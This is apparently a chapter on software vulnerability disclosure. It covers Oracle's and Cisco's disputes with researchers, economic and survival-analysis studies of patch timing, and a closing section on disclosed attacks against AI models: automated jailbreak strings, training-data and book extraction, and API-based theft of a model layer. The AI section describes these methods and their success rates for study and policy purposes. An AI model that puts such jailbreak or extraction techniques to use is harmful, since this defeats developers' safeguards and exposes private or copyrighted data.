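Oracle released the patches on 31 August, and many of them did not work. Litchfield (2005), in *Complete failure of Oracle security response and utter neglect*, explained that some only blocked the sample attacks he had sent. One sample contained a space, so Oracle's patch rejected any input containing one, but the attack also worked without it. Elsewhere Oracle had fixed a mistake properly but left the same mistake a few lines further down. Sun had done much the same in 1994, when its first mail patch stopped only 8LGM's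 script.

Litchfield told Oracle about the broken patches in February 2005. In October he was still waiting, so he wrote an open letter on Bugtraq that called for a new security chief and urged customers to phone Oracle and complain. Another member warned him that the public attack would make Oracle less willing to work with him. Litchfield replied that making vendors treat security properly was one of the main reasons for disclosure. He had worked with the security teams of most large vendors and ranked Oracle last.

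### Four patch days a year

Oracle considered monthly patches but settled on quarterly ones, starting on 18 January 2005. In *Oracle announces quarterly patching schedule* (Messmer, 2004), Davidson said customers were especially reluctant to shut down their systems while closing their books at the end of a quarter. Oracle would make exceptions for severe flaws, particularly if attackers already had an exploit.

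Customers had good reason to want fewer patch days. In *Oracles Quarterly Patch Plan Gets Cautious Nod* (Vaas, 2004), database security specialist Aaron Newman said each patch took an administrator four to five hours, including reading, backup, testing and installation. Microsoft had tools for sending a patch to thousands of servers, and Oracle had no tools as easy to use. But under a quarterly schedule, a finished patch waits more than six weeks on average for release, compared with about two weeks under Microsoft's monthly schedule.

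A schedule also helps only if the patches are ready on the day and work the first time. Litchfield complained in *Oracle, where are the patches???* (2006) that on the April 2006 patch day Oracle had complete patches for only a third of the versions it supported. Oracle had reissued the July 2005 patches nine times, and each time administrators might have to take their databases down again.

### Kornbrust's deadline

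In April 2005 the German researcher Alexander Kornbrust told Oracle that he would publish several flaws if its July update did not fix them, and offered more time if it needed any (Kornbrust, 2005). Oracle never asked for more time, and on 19 July he published six flaws that he had reported about two years earlier, together with workarounds. *Oracle dragging heels on unfixed flaws, researcher says* (Evers, 2005) quotes Oracle as saying it was "disappointed". A manager at eEye, which had fought Microsoft over delays, said that even Microsoft had never taken so long.

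By 7 October, 80 days after publication, Oracle had still not fixed a flaw, apparently one of the six, that let an outsider destroy a server by overwriting its files. Oracle had e-mailed Kornbrust to ask him to take down his advisories to protect its "confidential information", but he refused.

SCO released patches about two days after 8LGM's advisories, and Microsoft patched its web server two days after eEye published a flaw in it. Kornbrust gave Oracle far more notice than eEye had given Microsoft, but after he published, Oracle still did not release a patch before its next scheduled date.

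### Davidson's case against researchers

Two weeks after Kornbrust published, Davidson (2005), in *Security researchers problematic bunch?*, called it a myth that vendors fix flaws only when researchers threaten them. Her best argument was that patches take a lot of work. A programmer might change two lines of code in 20 minutes, but the vendor then has to check other versions, look for the same mistake in related code and make sure the fix breaks nothing. Oracle had once produced 78 fixes for a single vulnerability.

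This is a good argument against a five-day deadline and a fair one against 30 days, but it does not justify two years. Litchfield also complained that Oracle had skipped the steps she described, since it had left identical mistakes in nearby code.

Davidson accused some researchers of seeking fame or money. She wrote that some demanded payment and others threatened to present a flaw at Black Hat if Oracle did not fix it in three weeks. Oracle hired only discreet researchers. She added that Oracle found more than 75 percent of its significant flaws itself, a figure that outsiders could not check. Even if the figure was accurate, outsiders may have been finding almost a quarter of the significant flaws.

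### The workaround of January 2006

Litchfield's longest dispute with Oracle concerned a gateway that passes requests from a website to a database. Visitors could misuse the gateway to run powerful database procedures, so in 2001 Oracle gave it a list of procedures to refuse. Litchfield (2006) recounts in *The History of the Oracle PLSQL Gateway Flaw* that he spent four years finding ways around the list as Oracle patched each one. At one point Oracle e-mailed him that it would not fix flaws in the procedures, saying that nobody could get past the list anymore, and he got past it eleven minutes after reading the message.

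He wanted Oracle to replace the list with a list of permitted procedures. A bank's website might need only three, for transfers, payments and balances, and the gateway could refuse everything else, so no one would have to predict every dangerous request.

Litchfield reported another way around the list on 26 October 2005. According to eWeek's *Researcher Bares Oracle Zero-Day Flaw at Black Hat*, he had usually agreed to leave flaws out of his talks when Oracle said its patches were late. But when the January 2006 update didn't fix this flaw, he published a few lines that customers could add to their web server's settings to block the attack (*Workaround for unpatched Oracle PLSQL Gateway flaw*, Litchfield, 2006).

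Duncan Harris, who ran security assurance at Oracle, told Kirk (2006, *Oracle denies researcher's security claims*) that the workaround would break many of Oracle's own business applications and gave attackers "a very strong starting point". Both objections are reasonable. Litchfield had not explained the flaw, but anyone could see what his workaround blocked. Harris also said that the fix might miss the April update if Oracle had more pressing flaws to fix, but that Oracle could release an emergency patch if someone published an exploit. A researcher could easily conclude that publishing an exploit worked better than waiting.

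CERT Coordination Center's *Oracle PL/SQL Gateway fails to properly validate HTTP requests* (2006) records that Oracle fixed the flaw in its April update. Litchfield's post may have led Oracle to give the flaw higher priority, but customers still waited twelve weeks for the next patch day.

### What Oracle changed

Oracle did improve in some ways. Gartner had complained that customers could not tell how dangerous it was to skip a patch, and in its first quarterly update Oracle (2005) introduced a table for judging each flaw's severity. It also licensed a tool that scans code for mistakes. After Litchfield criticized Oracle's patch installer in August 2005, Davidson admitted in eWeek's *On Security, Is Oracle the Next Microsoft?* that the company had not adequately checked whether parts of a patch installed correctly. Her group began testing patches before releasing them.

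The flaws themselves were slower to disappear. iTnews' *Microsoft beats Oracle in security showdown* reports that, by Litchfield's count, Oracle had patched 233 database flaws over six years and Microsoft 59. The count partly reflects where researchers looked, and Litchfield's firm had consulted for Microsoft, but a four-to-one gap is hard to explain by those factors alone. In *Database Security Brief* (Litchfield, 2007), he thought Oracle might at last be clearing its backlog. That month it had fixed a flaw he reported in 2002, and 39 others from his firm were still waiting to be fixed.

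Davidson's view of outsiders barely changed. On 10 August 2015 she published the blog post "No, You Really Can't", which Jackson (2015) describes as scolding customers who took Oracle's programs apart to look for flaws or hired consultants to do it. She wrote that this broke their license agreement and that finding flaws was Oracle's job, adding that "we are pretty good at it" (Threatpost, *Oracle CSO*). Oracle removed the post within a day and told Fortune (2015) that it "does not reflect our beliefs". But CIO's *Oracle, still clueless about security* (2015) reported that the company had left her similar posts online.

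### Michael Lynn's talk

Michael Lynn worked for Internet Security Systems (ISS), which Christopher Klaus founded. Experts had long believed that an attacker could use a buffer overrun to crash a Cisco router but not to control it. Lynn found a way to take full control, as Princeton CITP's *ISS Caught in the Middle in Cisco Security Flap* explains. He planned to present it at Black Hat on 27 July 2005.

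Two days before the talk, ISS withdrew it at Cisco's urging. Cisco employees tore Lynn's pages out of the printed conference books. Lynn had prepared a substitute talk on internet telephony, but he resigned from ISS a few hours before his slot and gave the original one. "What I just did means I'm about to get sued by Cisco and ISS," he told the audience, according to a report quoted in *Cisco Harasses Security Researcher* (Schneier, 2005). He ended by asking whether anyone could give him a job.

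Cisco and ISS sued Lynn and Black Hat the same day. Their claims included copyright infringement and misuse of trade secrets (eWeek's *Cisco Suit Settled but Debate Rages*, 2005). Lynn settled the next day, agreeing never to repeat the talk and to return any Cisco source code (AP's *Cisco, Security Researcher Settle Dispute*, 2005). Neowin reported that he also had to erase his research and that he now faced an FBI investigation.

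Cisco called the talk "premature", which is odd because its releases since April had already fixed the flaw Lynn used (eWeek's *Lessons to Learn from Cisco vs. Lynn*). A better argument would have been that Lynn's method might also work with similar flaws nobody had patched yet. But customers who thought an attacker could only crash their routers had little reason to hurry to upgrade, and Lynn said he wanted them to upgrade. Moss (2005), in *Implications of the Lynn Cisco Research, and Moving Forward*, claimed that thousands of routers would have stayed unpatched without the talk. Moss founded Black Hat, one of the defendants, and gave no source for the number, but the effect is plausible.

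By November Cisco and ISS had dropped the suit against Black Hat, though the court order still barred the conference from distributing the talk. Moss wrote that researchers could generally trust Cisco's security staff, but not its marketing staff. He named Oracle as an example of how not to treat researchers. Cisco had not always gone to court over such talks. TaoSecurity's *Mike Lynn Settles* (2005) notes that a researcher called FX had presented attacks on Cisco routers at Black Hat in 2002 and 2003, and had published an exploit, without trouble.

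### Legal threats

Duo lists other finders who faced legal action. In 2001 the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, at a hacker conference because he had helped write software that removed the copy protection from Adobe's e-books. In 2008 Boston's transit authority obtained a restraining order against three MIT students who were about to present flaws in its tickets. The authority had attached their slides to its complaint, and the slides ended up online.

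Schneier argued after the Lynn case that companies have no incentive to improve security if they can suppress information about flaws. The famous lawsuits suppressed little, but they became famous because the finder had already spoken or was about to. Fear of prosecution had also kept Niels Ferguson from publishing details, and an unknown number of other finders stayed silent without saying why. People who test AI systems have since asked for legal protection for similar reasons.

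### Why they held out longer than Microsoft

The best-supported explanation is the lack of a mass outbreak. Gartner's Rich Mogull said in January 2006 that Oracle had never suffered one (Vaas, 2006, in *Gartner Disses Oracle Security*). Its databases usually sat deep inside company networks, where attackers had trouble reaching them. But when someone circulated an inactive worm aimed at Oracle databases, the company rushed out advice, even though the worm relied on careless settings rather than a flaw in the code. Oracle could evidently move fast when an attack looked close, which fits what Harris said about emergency patches. Cisco's routers had not had an outbreak like Code Red either, and Moss was warning that a router worm would soon be possible for the first time.

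Oracle and its customers both described patching as expensive, which is good evidence that it was. The expense explains why Oracle released patches rarely and why customers put up with this, but not why so many of the patches failed.

The evidence that customers could not easily leave is more indirect. Mogull said many were stuck on old versions of Oracle because other companies' programs depended on them, and a business that cannot upgrade its database would probably find replacing it even harder. In 2006 Gartner advised Oracle's customers to patch faster, whereas in 2001 it had told companies to consider dropping Microsoft's web server for a free rival. Cesar Cerrudo, another researcher who found flaws in Oracle's software, predicted on Bugtraq that nothing would change until security problems hurt Oracle's sales, as they had hurt Microsoft's.

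Legal threats explain the least about the two cases. Oracle's request to Kornbrust achieved nothing, and he and Litchfield kept publishing. Cisco did silence Lynn, but it had already written the patch.

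## What disclosure did to patching times

Publication made SCO patch faster but apparently had no such effect on Oracle, and neither case shows what a typical vendor did. Spafford's proposed experiment, which would have chosen at random which flaws to publish, would have settled the question, but it would have deliberately exposed users. The closest substitute came from economists at Carnegie Mellon University, where CERT was also based. They worked out when publication should make a vendor patch faster, then measured how long vendors took.

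### How a vendor picks a patch day

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models the release date of a patch as a business decision. The vendor must spend more to finish a patch sooner, but it bears only part of the losses its customers suffer while they wait, so it takes longer than would be best overall. Publishing the flaw increases the customers' losses, including the part the vendor bears, which gives the vendor a reason to finish sooner.

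An example with invented figures shows how this works. Suppose hurrying to release a patch on day t costs the vendor 8,100/t, so a patch on day 90 costs 90 and a patch on day 45 costs 180. Each day without a patch also costs the vendor 1 while the flaw is secret and 4 after publication. Customers' losses are larger than the vendor's but proportional to them.

If nobody ever publishes, the vendor's total cost is 8,100/t + t, which is lowest on day 90. If the finder publishes immediately, the total is 8,100/t + 4t, which is lowest on day 45. If the finder sets a 60-day deadline, the vendor would still prefer to wait until day 90, but it patches on day 60 because each day after the deadline costs it 4 and reduces the cost of hurrying by at most 2.25.

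| Finder publishes | Vendor patches | Vendor's losses from the flaw | Cost of hurrying | Vendor's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Day 90 | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Immediately | Day 45 | 180 | 180 | 360 |
| On day 60 | Day 60 | 60 | 135 | 195 |
| On day 45 | Day 45 | 45 | 180 | 225 |
| On day 30 | Day 45 | 90 | 180 | 270 |

Immediate publication halves the wait for a patch but doubles the losses, because attackers know about the flaw for all 45 days. The 60-day deadline does better than either secrecy or immediate publication, since the vendor hurries to release a patch before the deadline and publication then does no harm. Arora and colleagues also found that neither secrecy nor instant disclosure is the best policy, and that a policy maker can get patches out sooner by shortening the time before publication.

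In the example, a 45-day deadline would be even better for users. (The figures are invented, so the match with CERT's 45 days is a coincidence.) But a 30-day deadline is too short for this vendor, which still patches on day 45. The flaw is then public for 15 days before the patch, and losses rise back to 90, the same as if the finder had never disclosed it.

The most important assumption is that publication hurts the vendor as much as it hurts the customers. Suppose customers' daily losses still quadruple after publication, but the vendor's rise only from 1 to 1.5 because its customers can't easily leave. The vendor then lets the 60-day deadline pass and patches around day 73. The customers' losses come to about 114 on the same scale, so the deadline has left them worse off than secrecy would have. This may be roughly what happened to Oracle's customers when Kornbrust published.

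The value of a deadline also depends on how much of the damage the vendor bears. If we count everyone's losses and the cost of hurrying, the 60-day deadline beats secrecy only when the vendor bears less than two thirds of the losses. A vendor that paid for all the damage would choose the best day to release a patch without any pressure. Schneier likewise thought full disclosure necessary only until the law made vendors liable.

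Two other assumptions in the example are plainly false, though useful. The first is that a patch ends the losses on the day it comes out, whereas attackers were still breaking in through phf more than two years after the fix. The second is that hurrying costs money but never produces a bad patch, whereas users of Sun's mail program did get a bad patch.

### Measuring the effect

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora, Krishnan and colleagues tested whether vendors respond to publication as the model predicts. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus to compare when the vendor learned of each flaw, when the public did, and when a patch came out.

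The study used survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Here a flaw "survives" until the vendor patches it. The method can include flaws that were still unpatched when the study ended, which a simple average of patching times would leave out. It estimates the chance that a patch arrives at a given moment if none has arrived before then.

Disclosure made vendors about two and a half times as likely to patch. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), an earlier conference version of the work, had reported a similar effect, with vendors 137 percent more likely to patch, or about 2.4 times as likely.

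Making a patch two and a half times as likely on any given day can shorten the wait by a smaller factor. Suppose a vendor always needs 30 days to write and test a patch, and after that has a 2 percent chance of releasing it on any given day. The average wait is 30 days plus 50, or 80 days. If publication raises the daily chance to 5 percent, the average falls to 30 days plus 20, or 50 days, a drop of less than half. If the flaw becomes public on day 60 and is still unpatched, the total wait falls by an even smaller share, because most of it has already passed.

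The 2006 version also reported that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. That is a substantial gain, but users would be exposed to every attacker who read the announcement until the patch came out.

### How far to trust the two and a half

Finders chose which flaws to publish, so this comparison was not Spafford's experiment. It would understate the effect of disclosure if finders mostly published when a vendor was being slow, because public flaws would then tend to belong to slow vendors. It would overstate the effect if they often published when they knew a patch was nearly ready, as eEye did in 1999 with its web server flaw.

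Vendors were also under pressure to patch privately reported flaws, because they knew about CERT's 45-day rule and expected finders like Weld Pond to publish. The figure of two and a half therefore compares flaws that were already public with flaws that, in many cases, soon would be. The difference between a world with disclosure and one without it could well be larger, but these records can't show that.

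The blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) re-analyzed data that Arora and colleagues had released, covering 2001 to 2003. Before any adjustment, publicly disclosed flaws went unpatched longer than privately reported ones, the opposite of what supporters of disclosure would expect. The post suggests that finders tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and that vendors fixed those first. This explanation is sensible, and it is a reason not to trust a raw comparison, whichever side it favors.

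The post then fitted its own survival model and concluded that private reports took 35 percent longer to patch. That looks like a misreading, because a higher number in such a model means a quicker patch, and the number for private reports was higher. Its coefficients suggest that, for a flaw of average severity, vendors patched private reports faster in 2001 and 2002 but public ones faster in 2003. The post calls the model very poor, and the model explained only about 15 percent of the variation, so it doesn't refute the published result. But the answer changes from year to year and model to model, so "about two and a half" should not be treated as a constant.

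Patch quality is missing from all of this. A study of release dates would count even Oracle's faulty patches of August 2004 as patches.

### Which flaws and which vendors

Vendors patched severe flaws faster. That fits the model, since a severe flaw does more harm each day it stays open, and it suggests that vendors were not responding only to publicity. It also means that publicity may achieve more for a minor flaw than for a serious one, if the vendor would have patched the serious one quickly anyway. The 2016 post drew that conclusion from its regression, but it is weak support because the post appears to misread the results.

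Open source vendors, which let anyone read and change their programs' code, patched faster than vendors that keep their code closed. A likely reason is that patches take them less work. Users like der Mouse can write a fix and send it in, and a volunteer project need not test it as widely before release as Oracle did. A purely financial explanation is less likely, because many open source projects sell nothing.

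Vendors were slower to patch flaws that CERT/CC did not handle. Arora and colleagues suggest that CERT/CC had better communication with vendors and that its analysis of each flaw was useful to them. Its publication deadline, announced in advance, may also have helped. It was also harder for a vendor to dispute that a flaw was real when the report came from CERT/CC rather than an unknown finder.

In *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012) built another survival model to find out which factors affect when a patch appears, using data from the US government's vulnerability database, its computer emergency team and vendors' websites. They were studying a related question about vendors' behavior, not repeating the disclosure test.

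Lin, Hassan and Adams studied flaws shared by products from several organizations that assign official vulnerability numbers. In one group of these flaws, fixes came out a median of four days after disclosure. The median gap between the first and last products' patches ranged from 35 days to more than a year. The model includes only one vendor, but when several share a flaw, the first to release a patch may reveal it to people who attack the others' customers, and no single deadline will suit them all.

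### Attacks after publication

The model's jump from 1 to 4 assumes that publication brings more attacks. A honeypot, a computer that researchers connect to the internet only to see who attacks it, is a better way to check this than CERT's incident records, which depended on victims' reports. Since a honeypot has no real users, no legitimate traffic confuses the count.

*Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) uses traffic from 14 honeypots, recorded in nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. The researchers chose 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted attempts to exploit each one by matching the traffic against known attack patterns. They classed the flaws in each period as secret, public without a patch, or patched.

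The simplest comparison was of how attacks on each group changed from one period to the next. Publishing a flaw added 0.74 attacks a day on each computer, while patching a flaw that was already public removed 0.48. Patching a secret flaw, which also reveals it, added 0.25, though that increase is small enough to be chance.

In a regression that allowed for fixed differences between the flaws, the estimated effect of publication was only 0.11 attacks a day, about a seventh as much. In this analysis, attacks increased after a public flaw was patched. When Arora and colleagues also accounted for the time since publication and since the patch, patching a public flaw again reduced attacks. In all three analyses, attacks rose when a flaw became public without a patch, but the estimated size of the increase varied, as did the findings on whether a patch then reduced attacks.

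One problem is that only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, so a few popular targets could move the averages a lot. The paper's simulated curves are an extreme case. One shows about 35 attacks a day on each computer a year after publication, while the honeypots recorded an average of 0.45 a day for public flaws without a patch. The curves may be informative about whether attacks rise or fall, but not about how many to expect.

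Patches also seem to have helped attackers. On average, the first attack came 40 days after a flaw became public without a patch, but 16 days after if the patch came out at the same time. Arora and colleagues infer that attackers learned from the patches, as Robert Graham's colleague did with the Blaster flaw. They add that attackers would have little reason to study patches unless they expected many users to be slow to install them. Earlier work by Eric Rescorla, which they cite, found that a large share of users still hadn't protected themselves weeks after a warning.

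The honeypots also detected attacks on some flaws two to fifteen months before the flaws were published. This favors Rauch over Anderson on how often two people find the same flaw, but only slightly, because most of these attacks came in a single week in November 2002 and some may have been attempts on older flaws that looked similar in the traffic.

A honeypot also counts attempts rather than damage, and it attracts people who attack computers at random. Someone who quietly uses a secret flaw against one bank would never appear in its data. Such targeted attacks make a long wait for a patch dangerous, so the study probably understates the harm of secrecy.

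The timing of exploit code can favor attackers or defenders. According to Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, researchers who followed attacks and patching for 15 months found that attackers exploited flaws faster than defenders patched them in about nine of those months, while defenders were ahead in the other six.

### The vendor's share price

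More attacks on customers will make a vendor patch faster only if the vendor bears some of the loss. Rahul Telang and Sunil Wattal looked for that loss in share prices in a 2005 paper on vulnerability announcements. According to Arora and colleagues, Telang and Wattal found that vendors lost market value when flaws in their software became public.

Economists usually measure such a loss by estimating how much a company's shares would have moved with the market on the day of the news, then subtracting that from the actual movement. If the market rises 1 percent and the shares of a vendor that normally moves with it stay flat, the estimated loss is about 1 percent. The method is quick and does not depend on anyone's memory, but it also picks up the effect of any other news about the company that day.

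The finding answers part of Ben Liddicott's objection to Schneier, since investors, at least, think that harm to customers also harms the vendor. But publication will hurry a vendor only if it does the vendor less harm when a patch is ready than when one isn't, and if the managers who set the programmers' priorities care about the difference. SCO's managers did, by Lubkin's account, while Oracle's seem to have cared much less, at least about the flaws Kornbrust found.

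### Is it worth finding flaws at all?

According to Arora and colleagues, Rescorla argued in the 2004 paper *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* that disclosing flaws does more harm than good, and offered evidence that finding them does not improve software much.

Anderson's toy calculation shows how this could be true. Even if the vendor fixes all 10,000 bugs that the defender finds, 990,000 are left, and the lone attacker can expect to find 0.99 bugs a year instead of one, a reduction of one percent. Meanwhile, attackers learn about 10,000 flaws from the fixes before many users have installed them.

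The answer changes if there are fewer flaws. If a product has 200 serious ones and researchers remove 100, the attacker's job becomes about twice as hard. So it matters whether a product's flaws eventually start to run out. Oracle's record fits Rescorla's view, since Litchfield's firm still had dozens of flaws waiting after years of patches. SQL Server 2005 is evidence against it, but Microsoft had stopped normal work on SQL Server to search for flaws, rather than only patching what outsiders reported. Patching flaws one at a time may achieve little even if searching the whole program achieves a lot.

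Rescorla's argument also depends on attackers and defenders finding different flaws. If Rauch was right that other people have usually found the same ones, each fix removes a flaw that someone may already be using, however many others are left. Silvanovich's reason for shortening Google's deadline was that AI makes duplicate discoveries more likely. If so, AI also makes it more worthwhile to find and fix flaws.

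Even if Rescorla was right, his argument is mainly about whether to look for flaws. The patching studies are more useful to someone who has already found one and must decide what to do with it.

### Internal security programs

None of these studies measured whether publication makes a vendor write safer software. The patching studies counted the days until a fix, which a vendor can reduce by hiring more people to write fixes. Microsoft stopped work on Windows in 2002, which it would not have needed to do just to release fixes faster.

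Comparing public flaws with private ones could not have shown whether years of publicity had pushed a vendor to train its programmers and review its code. Both kinds of flaw would have become rarer, and the gap in patching times might have stayed the same. The honeypots could not have shown this either, because they counted attacks on existing flaws. A fall in the share price shows that the vendor had a reason to act, but a vendor might spend the money on lawyers or advertising instead.

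A proper test would have to follow many vendors for years, including some whose products researchers mostly ignored, and count the flaws in each new version. There were few large vendors to compare, and Microsoft, the most obvious case, faced both published flaws and worms in the same years. The counts were also hard to agree on, as the rival figures for Windows Server 2003 showed. Lipner's recollections are still better evidence of why Microsoft changed how it wrote software than any of the statistics.

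## Research papers shown to AI developers before publication

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By the following summer, researchers were sending AI developers private warnings like those Microsoft and Oracle had been getting for years. Three papers from 2023 and 2024 show how the developers responded. Most of the evidence comes from the researchers, because the developers said little publicly about what they had changed or why.

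### Automated jailbreaks, July 2023

At first people mostly wrote jailbreaks by hand. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) automated the work with a program that generates strings of odd-looking text. Adding these strings to a forbidden request makes a model comply with it.

The program built its strings using open models, which anyone can download and examine, but many of the strings also worked on commercial chatbots. By trying several strings for each request, Zou and colleagues got GPT-3.5 to comply with 87 percent of their harmful test requests. GPT-4 and the first version of Anthropic's Claude complied with about half, and the newer Claude 2 with about 2 percent. The low rate may not mean Claude 2 was much safer, since one of the open models had been trained on ChatGPT's answers, which made strings that worked on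 it especially likely to work on ChatGPT.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou et al., 2023) came out on 27 July 2023. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had been shown the results beforehand, but Metz (2023) reported in The New York Times that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had learned of the methods only earlier that week. On the day of publication, Willison (2023) tried one of the published attack strings on ChatGPT, and it still worked.

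The three companies told Metz they were working on stronger safeguards, but none named a specific fix. Zou and colleagues expected the strings in the paper to stop working soon. Zico Kolter, a co-author, saw no obvious solution to the larger problem because, he said, you can "create as many of these attacks as you want".

Longer notice, such as 90 days, would probably have made little difference. Companies can block known strings quickly, but readers could have used the paper's method to generate new ones, and nobody knew how to block the method. Researchers had spent almost ten years trying to stop similar attacks on image recognition systems, without success.

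Zou and colleagues held back some of their strings to limit misuse, but this probably achieved little because they released the program's code. By the standard Schneier set in 2001, the program looks more like an attack tool than a demonstration. Zou and colleagues argued that the techniques were simple, that similar ones had already appeared in other papers, and that any dedicated team would have found them. They added that handwritten jailbreaks were already easy to find, so theirs added little harm "for the time being". That was a reasonable judgment in 2023, but as they acknowledged, it becomes less convincing as people let AI models act on their own.

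Developers had still not stopped this kind of attack two years later. *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reported success rates of 76 percent on OpenAI's GPT-4o and 48 percent on o1-preview, both newer than any model in the 2023 tests. Those models are old by late-2026 standards, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current safeguards would work.

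### Training data from ChatGPT, November 2023

On 11 July 2023, while working on something else, Milad Nasr noticed that ChatGPT behaved strangely when a prompt took a certain form. By 31 July, his team had worked out that the model was reproducing text from its training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes how they used this behavior to extract more than 10,000 passages of that data for about $200. Some of the output contained real contact details.

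The researchers sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August and published on 28 November, 90 days later, following the convention that Google's Project Zero had made familiar. By then the attack no longer worked, according to SecurityWeek. But CPO Magazine noted that OpenAI had made no public statement about the report, so outsiders could not tell what the company had changed or when.

The researchers did not think OpenAI had fixed the underlying problem. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a post about the paper, distinguishes patching an exploit from fixing a vulnerability. A developer can train a model to refuse one odd kind of prompt, or filter such prompts out, but the model has still memorized the text, and somebody may find another way to extract it. Oracle made the same kind of patch in 2004, when it blocked only Litchfield's sample attacks. Oracle could have corrected the mistakes in its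 code, but it is much less clear what OpenAI could have corrected.

The case also supports Rauch's view of duplicate discoveries, because several other people independently came across the same strange behavior in early August, within a month of Nasr. But like Nasr at first, they did not realize that the output was training data. The researchers estimated that people had spent over a billion hours with ChatGPT, and as far as they knew, nobody else had noticed how much it could leak. The danger during the 90 days was mostly that someone who had already seen the behavior would examine it more closely.

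Seven of the paper's ten authors worked at Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI. Schneier's complaint that Google isn't neutral when it publishes its rivals' flaws applies here too, although the team gave OpenAI the standard notice and warned the makers of the open models it tested.

Two years later, commercial models still reproduced memorized text. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract whole books from four of them. In single runs with *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they recovered about 96 percent of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 77 percent from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70 percent from xAI's Grok 3 and 4 percent from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They needed a jailbreak for the Claude and GPT models but not for the other two. *Harry Potter* was an extreme case, since most of their attempts with other books recovered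 10 percent or less.

Ahmed and colleagues told all four developers on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. On 9 December the procedure still worked on some of the systems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available on Claude's website and apps by late November, but Ahmed and colleagues do not attribute this to their report, and developers often replace old models. As with phf, some instances of the flaw may disappear because the product is withdrawn.

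The developers had good reason to solve this problem, because copyright owners were suing them and a German court had ruled against OpenAI over memorized text. That ruling is now under appeal. Anderson's cash machine example suggests that companies take more care when they have to pay for the harm. If AI developers still could not stop the extraction after years of warnings, it was most likely because stopping it is hard, not because they did not care.

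### Part of a commercial model, March 2024

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two of OpenAI's older models by sending queries through its programming interface. A layer is one stage of the calculation that turns a prompt into an answer. This cost less than $20 and also revealed the models' widths, which OpenAI had kept secret. A model's width is a rough clue to its overall size. The team used the same method on the model behind ChatGPT at the time, but measured only its width.

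According to a post by the researchers, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they thought of the method in 2020 but realized only in October 2023 that it would work on commercial models. They notified the affected companies that December. Google changed its interface after the 90 days had passed, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. The first version of the paper is dated 11 March.

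OpenAI and Google restricted queries that combined two optional settings. One let customers make particular words more or less likely, and the other showed the probability the model assigned to each word. The attack still works without the combination, but it costs about ten times as much. Anthropic was never vulnerable because it had not offered the first setting. OpenAI and Google could have removed that setting, but some customers used it for legitimate work. A developer's exposure still depends on which settings it offers, and it can change those at any time.

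| Paper | Developers told | Published | What changed | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Earlier the same week | 27 July 2023 | No specific fix announced; companies could block the published strings | The method, still effective on newer models in 2025 |
| Nasr and colleagues | 30 August 2023 | 28 November 2023 | The attack stopped working | Memorized text, still extractable from some models in December 2025 |
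| Carlini and colleagues | December 2023 | 11 March 2024 | Google and OpenAI restricted two settings | The attack itself, at a higher cost |

The 90-day wait worked best for Carlini and colleagues because the companies had a specific feature to switch off. OpenAI also had 90 days to deal with the training data leak, but it blocked only one way of triggering it.

The interface change is weak evidence that publication puts pressure on AI developers. Someone who copies part of OpenAI's model harms OpenAI, so the company had a strong reason to act even without publication. The harm from a jailbreak falls mostly on other people, as with the software flaws that Schneier called an externality. Developers showed the least progress on Zou's jailbreaks, but they also had the least notice and the hardest problem to fix, so we can't tell from this case how much a lack of incentive mattered.

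### Permission to test

Carlini and colleagues asked OpenAI for permission before they attacked its models. OpenAI agreed, confirmed that their results were accurate, and asked them not to publish the width of the GPT-3.5 models. The researchers kept the width secret and deleted the data. The arrangement protected both sides, but it also let OpenAI decide which of its models they could test. They ran the full attack only on models they had permission to attack.

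Most people who look for jailbreaks don't have an arrangement like this. To test a safeguard, they have to try to make the model do what its developer forbids, which can look like misuse. SCO had no way to stop 8LGM from studying its programs on 8LGM's own machines, but someone studying a commercial chatbot usually needs an account, which the developer can close.

In 2024 Shayne Longpre of MIT and other researchers proposed that AI developers offer a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or ban people who test a product in good faith and follow stated rules. The promise not to ban people matters as much as the promise not to sue them, since a ban can end a project without a lawsuit. In 2025 Longpre and others proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programs that cover more than security bugs and include a safe harbor, and a shared system for passing reports to every developer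 affected.

AI developers now let researchers publish some jailbreaks, depending on the company and the kind of jailbreak. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws, four of which belong to AI developers. Anthropic's vulnerability program, Google's AI program and OpenAI's security program allow public disclosure, but OpenAI's separate form for reporting harmful content does not. Of the four, only Anthropic's program accepts anonymous reports.

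Google recognizes four kinds of prompt attack, but its program covers only three, and it sends reports of forbidden content elsewhere. A researcher might therefore be able to use the program to report that a model revealed someone's private data, but would probably have to report hateful output through another channel with different rules.

Permission to publish is also different from safe harbor. A company could let researchers publish the flaws they report and still close the accounts they used to find them. Longpre and colleagues call safe harbor "essential" and say difficult questions about researchers' liability remain. Researchers whose jailbreaks fall outside a program's scope still have good reason to ask first, as Carlini's team did.

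### FLARE-AI

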